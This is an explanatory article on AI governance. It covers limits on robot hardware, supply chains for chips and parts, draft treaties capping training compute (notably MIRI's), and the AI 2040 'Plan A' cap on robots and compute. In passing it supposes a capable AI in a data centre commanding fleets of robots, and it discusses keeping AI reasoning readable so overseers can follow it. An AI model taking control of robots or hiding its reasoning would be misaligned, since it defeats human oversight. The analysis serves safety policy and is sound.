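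*This Week in Robotic Learning #11*, a newsletter, suggests allowing imports of cheap Chinese robot bodies but requiring every robot in the United States to run a certified American or allied control layer, including its operating system, networking and safety software. The manufacturer would have to make that layer replaceable and could not send the robot's data to China. The newsletter cites a congressional committee's 2025 allegation that Unitree robots came with an undocumented tunnel for remote access.

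Certified control software seems better than the American import ban at separating dangerous robots from useful ones. A distrusted manufacturer would no longer control updates to the control layer, and American researchers could keep buying affordable hardware. But a humanoid also has small controllers in its joints, and someone would have to check that these contained no hidden instructions. If most robots ran the same certified software, one flaw in it could also expose all of them.

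### Robots run from a data centre

A limit on onboard computing would not by itself stop AGI from controlling robots, because the AI doesn't have to run inside the robot. MERICS reports that humanoids in impressive demonstrations are often following a script or being controlled remotely by a human operator. A capable AI in a data centre could take the operator's place.

Distance limits only some kinds of remote control. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says that a humanoid must coordinate 20 to 40 main joints, often about a thousand times a second. Signals in optical fibre travel too slowly for a data centre more than 100 kilometres away to reply within a thousandth of a second, even with no other delays. The robot must therefore use its own processor to balance. A decision to walk to the kitchen or pick up a cup can wait much longer, so a distant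 AI could make it.

A limit on onboard computing would still be useful. A robot that relied on a data centre for its general abilities would lose them when the connection failed, whereas a robot with an AGI on board could continue alone. The authorities could therefore disrupt an attack by data-centre-controlled robots by cutting the mobile network, although everyone else would lose service too. The data centre's operator might also notice thousands of robots receiving strange orders.

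The limit would work much better if combined with the ban on unauthorised wireless reception, which would block orders from an outside AI. The combination would have a major drawback, because a robot under both rules could use neither a large model of its own nor one in a data centre. Governments could instead let robots connect to a few approved data centres, but an attacker who broke into one of those might gain control of every robot it served.

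Regulators would also have to revise the limit often. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Targets Advanced Humanoid Applications* (2025) lists the Thor computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. If each of a model's internal numbers takes half a byte, that memory can hold at most 256 billion of them, and nothing else. As algorithms improve, a computer that is too small to run an AGI when a robot is sold might be able to run one a few years later.

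### Robot processors

Vermeer and colleagues expect inspections to become difficult once there are very many robots. Governments might find it easier to control a part that every dangerous robot needs, as they do with AI chips, whose production depends on ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories.

Nvidia leads in robot processors. *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share* (Liao, 2026) puts Nvidia at 69%, Intel at 11%, Qualcomm at 5% and AMD at 2%. For humanoids alone, Edaily's *엔비디아 61% vs 테슬라 5%…로봇용 AI칩 시장 격차 뚜렷* (2026) reports an estimate of 61% for Nvidia and 5% for Tesla. A widely quoted figure of over 80% is less useful here because it includes robots whose makers used only Nvidia's training software (Humanoid.guide).

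Robot makers depend on Nvidia less than these shares suggest. Tesla adapted its car computer for its Optimus humanoid, and Qualcomm has launched a processor for humanoids. McKinsey finds no shortage of such processors and says the harder problem is combining them into a safe, certified system. A company cut off from Nvidia would lose time and convenient software, but it could probably still build a robot.

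American export rules mostly ignore these chips. The Thor's advertised speed is 2,070 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, but that counts a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the export formula leaves out. Without the shortcut the speed is about half as high, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly:

1,035 × 4 ≈ 4,100

This is just below the main TPP limit of 4,800 for AI chips and about a quarter of the H100's TPP. NVIDIA (2025) lists a related Thor computer for cars under export class 4A994.L, which has much lighter controls than the class for AI-chip computers. MERICS expects that robot chips could face tighter controls as they become more powerful. Several leading Chinese humanoid makers, including Unitree and AgiBot, were among the first to receive the Thor, so tighter controls would affect them quickly.

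Powerful processors are probably the best part to control if the aim is to keep AGI models out of robots. Any company can design them, but only a few advanced chip factories can make them. Controlling them would do little to limit the number of simpler robots, which can use older chips from many suppliers.

### Joints and screws

An actuator is the assembly of motor, gears and electronics that moves a joint. McKinsey estimates that actuators account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. Most humanoid makers design their own, so no company dominates production, and a limit on actuators would mean inspecting nearly every robot company.

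Some of the parts inside actuators come from fewer suppliers. According to Humanoid.guide (2026), the Japanese firm Nabtesco has 65% of the market for RV gears, a heavy-duty type. For the lighter harmonic drives, it puts the share of another Japanese firm, Harmonic Drive Systems, at 50%, well below the 80% that CSET cited, and China's share at 42%. Chinese suppliers are 30 to 70% cheaper, so Japan's position may weaken further.

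Production of precision screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, is more concentrated. According to MERICS, Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning in robots. McKinsey expects shortages of planetary roller screws, which carry heavier loads and have few makers and few substitutes. Germany and Japan could slow production of some advanced humanoids by restricting these screws. But designers can reduce the need for them by using more rotating joints, and Chinese firms have a strong reason to learn to make the screws themselves. Learning to make them would be hard, but much easier than copying ASML's lithography machines.

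### Magnets

Rare-earth magnets let a small motor produce a large force. The International Energy Agency finds that in 2024 China made 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets (the strong type used in motors) and refined 91% of the rare earths for magnets. Enlit World reports that China's share of refining fell to 85% in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher production in Malaysia. Among robot parts, magnets come closest to the concentration of advanced chipmaking, although one country dominates the supply rather than one company.

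China's export controls on magnets have already delayed a humanoid robot, Tesla's Optimus. Fortune reported that, after China began requiring export licences in April 2025, Elon Musk said the rule had affected Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says those licences are still required for seven elements, including two that improve high-performance magnets. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) says China has suspended its wider controls of October 2025 until January 10, 2027.

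The 2025 licences also show that restricting magnets would be a poor way to limit dangerous robots. Car factories in several countries had to cut production or close temporarily because electric cars need the same materials. A licensing office could ask buyers what they planned to build, but it would have trouble checking the answer once the magnets were inside motors. Magnets also have no connection to a robot's intelligence, so restricting them would affect a hospital delivery cart as much as a humanoid running an AGI.

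Other countries could not escape such a limit quickly. The IEA expects existing magnet plants outside China, including planned expansions, to meet less than 20% of those countries' demand in 2035. The countries could reduce their need somewhat, as Japan did when it cut its use of rare earths by 30% after Chinese export controls in 2010. But only China could impose the limit, and its own factories, which make most of the world's humanoids, would be exempt unless it agreed to restrict them too.

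## How would a treaty limit who makes and owns AI chips?

No single government could limit the world's AI chips, although China could restrict the supply of magnets by itself. A limit that bound both the United States and China would need an agreement between them.

Nobody has negotiated such a treaty, but researchers have drafted several. The approach goes back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which proposed banning any AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10^21. Governments would report where their large concentrations of chips were. The draft did not limit how many chips anyone could make or own, and it left enforcement to an agency that governments would negotiate later.

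Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed text. MIRI, an organisation in Berkeley, California, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out the articles of a treaty with a reason for each. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

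### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would found the coalition, and other countries would join. At first, only the two founders would sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either founder could veto its decisions.

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because those countries lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to persuade or pressure almost every other country to take part.

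TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, but it would be awkward for Taiwan to sign a treaty because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does for nuclear materials.

### Limits on training

The agreement would treat training runs differently according to their size:

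- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code, its data and the planned amount of compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models are already public, so governments could not stop people from using them, but could stop people from improving them with a lot of extra compute.

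Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute went into it, but they settle for compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for setting the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The ban would begin at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold by the middle of that year.

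The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. By monitoring training runs above the threshold, the technical body would also learn how fast training methods were improving.

A treaty's limit on computing also depends on how it counts operations. Miotti's draft defined a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, although developers now do much of their training on shorter ones. The MIRI text counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not get under the limit by changing the number format.

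### Why sixteen chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Chips would count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s fill two of Nvidia's servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a well-funded university lab has roughly that many chips.

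The limit follows from the training thresholds. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s do:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold within three weeks but would need two years or more to reach the ban threshold.

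The large data centre in the earlier example, with 20,000 H100s, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters does not restrict large sites like this, so the agreement relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what they are computing. If the inspectors could not tell what a site was computing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

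Governments would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit and move it to a declared site. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of these chips. A broken chip would count as working until someone destroyed it under supervision.

The chips could remain privately owned. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues think chips have to be physically consolidated for now, because today's chips are not secure enough for inspectors to monitor from a distance. Consolidation would also make the chips easier to disable if a government broke the agreement.

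Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should track existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. Others would prefer to track only new chips, since these will soon provide most of the world's computing power. The arithmetic supports Scher and colleagues. About 325 H100s running for 90 days at 40% efficiency would reach the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and smugglers have moved far more chips than that in a single case. But this threshold would be demanding to enforce, because the coalition would have to find illegal clusters of a few hundred chips.

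Someone could also evade the limit by putting 16 chips in each of 21 buildings and training one model over the internet. The agreement would count the chips as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected. This is one reason the agreement restricts research into distributed training.

### Factories, sales and research on better chips

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer:

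| Product | Buyer in a member country | Buyer outside the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of the whole Executive Council | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation, and tracked |

The treaty would make chips easier to buy than factory equipment because chips are usually useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Members would have to give a year's notice before withdrawing, but a year is short compared with the life of a factory. Refusing to sell to non-members would also give other countries a reason to join.

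As a side effect, the equipment rule would let each founder hold back the other's chip industry. ASML would need China's consent to deliver a lithography machine to a factory in Arizona, and America's consent to deliver one to a factory in Shanghai. This might reassure both founders, or it might stop nearly all new construction and preserve the lead of whoever had the most factories when the rule took effect.

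The agreement would also restrict research into better chips and better ways of making them. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre would be easier to hide. A new manufacturing method might let a country make AI chips without the few suppliers that inspectors can watch. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

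An earlier version of these rules, *Article VIII*, was broader, covering any improvement that made AI development more efficient and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November 2025 text covers only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly allows work on specific applications. But the wording on chips barely changed. Nvidia and its competitors make their money by selling a faster chip every year or two, so they would have a strong reason to oppose this clause. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets.

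### Production quotas

The MIRI agreement would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth for approved uses. It is meant to prevent stockpiling, because a country with many spare chips could build superintelligence sooner after leaving the agreement. The text gives no number and does not require the Council to set one.

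Production caps are rare in such proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found them in only two. The other is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 plan for a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt large training runs worldwide. Its quotas would work like this:

1. National and international authorities define a high-performance AI chip, for example by its memory bandwidth or its score on a standard test.
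2. Chip-producing countries agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. The plan suggests the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, working through a treaty or an alliance of producers.
3. A manufacturer needs a licence to make more than a set number of chips.
4. It records every batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger.
5. National regulators and international inspectors compare the ledger with the factory's output and shipping records, partly through surprise visits.

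A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could be fined, lose its licence or be barred from buying lithography machines and design software. The suggested list of countries does not include China. Unless China joined, Huawei could expand freely while the quotas limited its competitors.

The plan borrows from two existing systems. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, coordinates its members' output for economic and strategic reasons.

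The drug quotas are the better model for deciding how many chips to make, but they work because patients need a doctor's prescription to get a controlled drug. AI chips have no similar check and go to whoever pays the most. If supply were short, the richest AI companies, which the quota is meant to slow down, could outbid hospitals and universities. The plan's separate export rules would cap how many chips a foreign buyer could purchase, but domestic buyers would need a similar cap.

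Chipmakers might object to quotas less than one would expect, because scarcity would raise chip prices, as OPEC's quotas can for oil. But oil exporters sell most of their oil abroad, whereas the United States is home to both the largest seller of AI chips and the largest buyers, so it would bear much of the added cost.

A chip quota slows growth in the total number of chips, which affects every use of them, from training to weather forecasting. It does not stop anyone from using the millions of existing chips for a dangerous training run. A cap on training forbids such runs directly and lets the number of chips grow, but it works only if inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

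*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing while everyone obeys a pause, a government that starts a secret project later can catch up with the frozen frontier faster. In its example, a follower six months behind the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This risk is the best argument for combining a pause with a chip quota, which would slow the growth in compute. A quota need not stop growth altogether, and some proposals would allow production to rise quickly.

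### Limits a thousand times apart

Proposals differ widely in how much training they would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025). The table adds Miotti's original draft and shows how long 20,000 H100s running at 40% efficiency would take to reach each ban's limit.

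| Proposal | Ban on training above | Time on 20,000 H100s | Licensing or monitoring above | Thresholds for computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 draft | 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | 15 days | Not specified | Not specified |
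| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 4 years | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s; ban above about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 4 years | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s; ban above about 100,000 |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others, because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives it only as an example and would leave the choice to experts.

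Much of the disagreement is about whether AI had already gone far enough by 2025. MIRI's threshold would push developers back below that year's leading models, to leave a margin for error. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would let them continue for a while, because it allows training runs a hundred times larger than 10^25 FLOP. MIRI reports that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

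The proposals also use different rules to support the training limit. A low limit is useful only if inspectors can find small clusters, so the MIRI text would have governments register groups of chips small enough to fit in a cupboard. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on large sites. *A Narrow Path* would also cap computing speed, and that cap would often matter more than the training limit, since 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running AI systems as well as training them, while the MIRI agreement mostly does not restrict running them.

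Aguirre would instead start with the US government, which would ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training above the limit. It would then press other countries to follow. This could happen much sooner than a treaty, but China would have promised nothing in return.

Miotti in 2023 and Scher and colleagues in 2025 both chose 10^24 FLOP, but training methods had improved so much in between that the same amount of compute could train a considerably better model than it could two years earlier.

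### Better algorithms

This improvement is the most serious objection to any limit on compute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that even a limit on training compute below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites studies finding that as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower figure is close to the halving every eight months that Egan cited. The higher one comes from a December 2025 analysis by MIRI, where Barnett works, of how quickly developers can match what others have already achieved.

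Sixteen H100s need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 20 months after one year of progress, and in less than seven months after two. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, the training time would fall to one month after one year.

Miotti proposed that governments meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a way to set new ones. Regulators would test models on a broad range of tasks and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before.

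Lowering the limits works only for a while. At a threefold improvement each year, the unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After four years the limit would be a fifth of an H100, about as powerful as an ordinary gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

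They would therefore restrict the research itself, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". Besides steady progress, they worry that a single invention could bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold in one step. An entirely different kind of AI might need so little compute that the thresholds would be useless. They consider a research ban feasible because few people work at the frontier. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds of people are critical.

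This reply is logically sound, but it makes the treaty depend on its least enforceable rule, the limits on research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect new ideas. Barnett notes that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett still thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

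AI that can do AI research would make the agreement harder to enforce. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much, so the agreement could let people keep running them freely. A year later, Barnett described AI companies as racing to automate AI research. Once a model can do that work, the coalition would have to monitor what people use existing models for, even on clusters of only a few chips, as well as interview human researchers.

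### Medicine and science

A treaty that restricts chips would also affect people who have no interest in superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues say most useful AI could continue. Hospitals and companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres. The agreement encourages research on specific uses, such as diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The technical body could also approve training above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

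These exceptions would protect specialised tools quite well, but they would do little for a scientist who wanted a more capable general model, because the agreement is meant to hold back general ability. If such a model would have found a cure sooner, patients would suffer from the delay. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the agreement's drawbacks and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh it. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a treaty would not reduce it much, could reasonably reject the agreement.

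The exceptions would also require paperwork. Suppose a Brazilian hospital wanted to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about three months' work for 16 H100s. It would have to show its code and patient data to the technical body, under rules against copying, and get approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body could ease this by granting whole classes of medical models a presumption of approval, but either inspector could still refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

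Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the system, since it centralises chips and tracks researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This gives Americans and Chinese a reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it is less reassuring for the other members, who would give up control over their own chips without getting a vote on the Executive Council.

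## How would a joint cap on robots and compute work?

The treaties described so far would limit AI chips but mostly not robots. *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, limits both. It describes year by year how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and calls this recommended path Plan A. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the authors put the chance of it happening at only 3 to 15%.

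Plan A is much more permissive than the MIRI agreement. It lets the numbers of chips and robots multiply every year and lets AI improve until about 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. Developers then pause while researchers work out how to make stronger systems safe. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

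### Audited data centres and special zones

In the scenario, the limits arrive in stages:

1. In 2029 the United States and China make a deal. Large owners of chips and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. Developers stop all new training but keep running existing models.
2. Chip factories sell only to licensed customers, and owners move their existing chips into data centres that both sides audit. Most other countries join, forming a "Consortium".
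3. In 2030 training resumes under joint rules. Developers publish records of how they train their models, while customers' use of the models stays private.
4. As AI begins to run factories, governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor the data centres.
5. Governments cap the total number of robots and the total amount of compute. Companies pay for permits, and most of the money goes to citizens.

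The second step depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.

Plan A's special economic zones would be watched more closely than their surroundings, unlike most such zones, which have looser rules than the rest of the country. China, for example, set up zones of the usual kind to attract foreign investors. The contributor explains that the same biotechnology that cures cancer could also produce weapons, so every party to the deal would want to see what the factories in Plan A's zones were making. The zones would also keep enormous factories away from people's homes. Their main advantage for a cap on robots is that inspectors could count machines in a limited number of places.

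The permits work like the cap-and-trade schemes some governments use for pollution. A government fixes the total, requires a permit for each unit and lets companies trade permits, so the price rises until demand fits the cap. Officials don't have to decide whether a hospital or a car factory should get a robot. The hospital could still be outbid, as it could under a quota on chips, but the public would at least receive the money paid for permits.

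### The numbers for 2032

Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review that largely endorses the plan, discusses its scenario for 2032, in which the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

Both caps are very high by present standards. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and the cap would allow the United States alone more than 300 times as many. Denain and Rivière thought the world might plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. For the United States to have 80 million robots two years later, it would need either AI-run factories that expand much faster than human-run ones or a broad definition of a robot.

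Accounts of how fast the cap rises seem to conflict. The reviewer quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that governments would limit growth to about one doubling a year. Most likely, the fourfold limit applies to machines and the doubling to the economy. Output also depends on inputs such as land and energy, which don't quadruple when the number of robots does. In the scenario, output grows by roughly 85% a year once the controls are in place, which is close to a doubling.

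The growth of compute also slows. In a supplement to the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by between 26% and 100% a year (at most a doubling) until 2040.

A limit of fourfold growth a year is loose. Kokotajlo expects that the numbers of chips and robots would double once or twice a year if production were the only constraint, and even two doublings would only reach the limit. The cap would restrain companies only if they could expand faster. The scenario assumes that they can by 2032, which is why they pay so much for permits.

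### What the permits would pay for

The authors use an economic model to estimate the income from permits, but a simple illustration gives a similar result for the first year. Suppose the United States starts the year with 20 million robots and ends it with 80 million, and each new robot needs one permit:

60 million × $200,000 = $12 trillion

That is about 40% of everything the American economy produced in 2025. The scenario has the government pay a "Citizen's Dividend" to every American adult, starting at $45,000 in 2032. Permits for robots alone could pay it to this many people:

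$12 trillion ÷ $45,000 ≈ 267 million

The United States has roughly that many adults today. But in the scenario, the government distributes only the "majority" of the fees, according to an article on Webull, so compute permits would have to make up the difference.

The income would be less steady than this suggests. If companies buy each permit once and keep it for the robot's lifetime, the government earns money only while the fleet is growing. Doubling the fleet from 80 to 160 million would bring in $16 trillion at the same price, or about $60,000 per adult, but a fleet that stopped growing would bring in almost nothing. Permits that expired every year would avoid this problem.

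Later dividends depend on extraordinary growth. Hamamoto reports that they reach about $1 million per person by 2035, in 2025 dollars. Paying that to 267 million people would cost $267 trillion a year, nearly nine times the output of the American economy in 2025. The version Astral Codex Ten described in July had dividends of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, so the authors have already changed these figures a good deal. They say they are uncertain about the figures but more confident that AI would make governments very rich.

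A permit price of $200,000 could be plausible if robots can do what the scenario assumes. A robot that replaced a worker at Binder's figure of $30 an hour would earn back that price in about 6,700 hours, or nine months of almost continuous work. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor would expect a higher price under the plan's own assumptions. But wages for such work would probably fall as tens of millions of robots started doing it, and companies would then bid less for permits.

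Many people doubt that robots will be so useful so soon. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubts that the economy could realistically grow by 50% in one year, as it does in Plan A in 2032. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* records that Timothy B. Lee, who expects capable humanoids to spread over decades, found the whole scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. If they are right, companies will want fewer robots than the cap allows, permits will cost almost nothing and there will be almost no dividend. That would not be a disaster, because people would still have their jobs, whereas in the scenario fewer than one in five Americans has a job by the late 2030s.

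### Why limit robots too?

Kokotajlo says the cap on growth is not one of Plan A's core principles. Governments in the scenario add it because they fear such fast growth would be destabilising, and they welcome the revenue. Plan A could therefore drop the robot permits, control only AI development, and keep most of its structure.

One source of instability is the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have gained on China's by a factor of:

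2.5^10 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 9

The United States could then easily overpower China, and China would know this years in advance. A joint cap lets both countries grow quickly while keeping them at roughly the same pace.

The other reason to include robots is that they could undo a limit on chips. Plan A is supposed to be reversible. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built under it, leaving each with roughly the compute it had before. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that this would achieve little if the chip factories survived, since they could soon fill new data centres. Destroying the factories as well would not be enough, because billions of robots could quickly build more.

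Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every one to two years. At that rate, a country left with a quarter of its machinery would need two doublings, or roughly two to four years, to recover. A country left with a sixteenth would need four to eight years. On this simple model, halving the number of surviving robots adds only one to two years. A government in a race would also put its robots to work on chip factories first, so it could restore chip production sooner than the rest of its economy. A cap on robots would delay recovery somewhat after a breakdown, but a long delay would require a cap much tighter than one a country could reverse with fourfold growth.

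Stopping chip production would be simpler, but the proposal allows more chips to be made for two reasons. The first is to have AI improve mainly through more compute and less through better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The second is that extra compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, such as using a large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one that reasons in numbers nobody can interpret.

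### How to divide the cap

A worldwide total is of little use until governments agree on each country's share. According to Hamamoto, the scenario gives the United States 35% of both compute and robots, China 20% and all other countries 45%. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious split that both sides would see as natural. The usual candidates give very different answers:

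| Basis for the split | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute before the deal, in the scenario | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Industrial robots in use today | About a tenth | A little under half | The rest |
| World population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Plan A's split of robots and compute | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The United States would like to divide compute according to current holdings but would reject the same rule for robots. China would prefer the opposite. Under Plan A, each side gives up some of its advantage in the field where it leads. China's share of compute rises from 8% to 20%, and the United States gets a larger share of robots than its current industry would justify.

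China would give up a great deal in return. If the split applied to the 2032 cap, an American limit of 80 million robots would mean about 46 million for China, which has four times as many people. That is one robot for every four Americans and one for every 30 Chinese. China now makes nearly all the world's humanoids, so it would have to hold back its own industry while Americans caught up. Chinese negotiators would surely ask for more robots, more compute or both.

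American negotiators would have their own complaint. Davidson warns that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute and, since developers publish their methods, in algorithms too. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. If both sides destroyed them, they would be left with protected stocks of chips, divided as they were before the deal, and the United States would again have about ten times as much compute as China. The shares that the United States can safely accept therefore depend on whether it believes both sides would destroy the data centres.

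Most of the 45% for everyone else would go to countries that have nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories, such as France, India and South Korea. The dividend would also be unequal. People outside the United States would receive $1,200 on average in 2032, compared with $45,000 for American adults. Hamamoto reports that the authors consider this gap a concession to political reality and do not claim it is fair.

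The shares would also need revising, and the scenario has no set procedure for that. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that decisions based on bargaining power are unlikely to be wise, although the Consortium in the story keeps making wise ones. In a reply to that essay, one of the scenario's authors defends letting countries settle matters case by case and invites critics to propose something better. The case-by-case approach may be good enough for safety rules that both sides want, but it seems much weaker for shares of a cap, where one country's gain is another's loss and each permit is worth $200,000.

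### Counting robots, or leaving them out

Because permits would be so expensive, a great deal of money would depend on how the cap defined a robot. If wheeled robots such as vacuum cleaners counted, less than two and a half years' production at the 2025 rate would use up the whole American cap for 2032. Nobody would pay $200,000 for a permit to run a vacuum cleaner, so a broad definition would wipe out cheap robots. A narrow definition would lead companies to design machines that fell just outside it.

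Even a good definition of a robot would change what companies build. If every robot needed one permit, companies would have a reason to build one machine with eight arms instead of four machines with two arms each. The fleet could become much more productive without getting any larger. Governments could instead base permits on weight, strength or number of joints, but companies would find ways to game each of these too. Counting chips in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips, avoids most of this problem.

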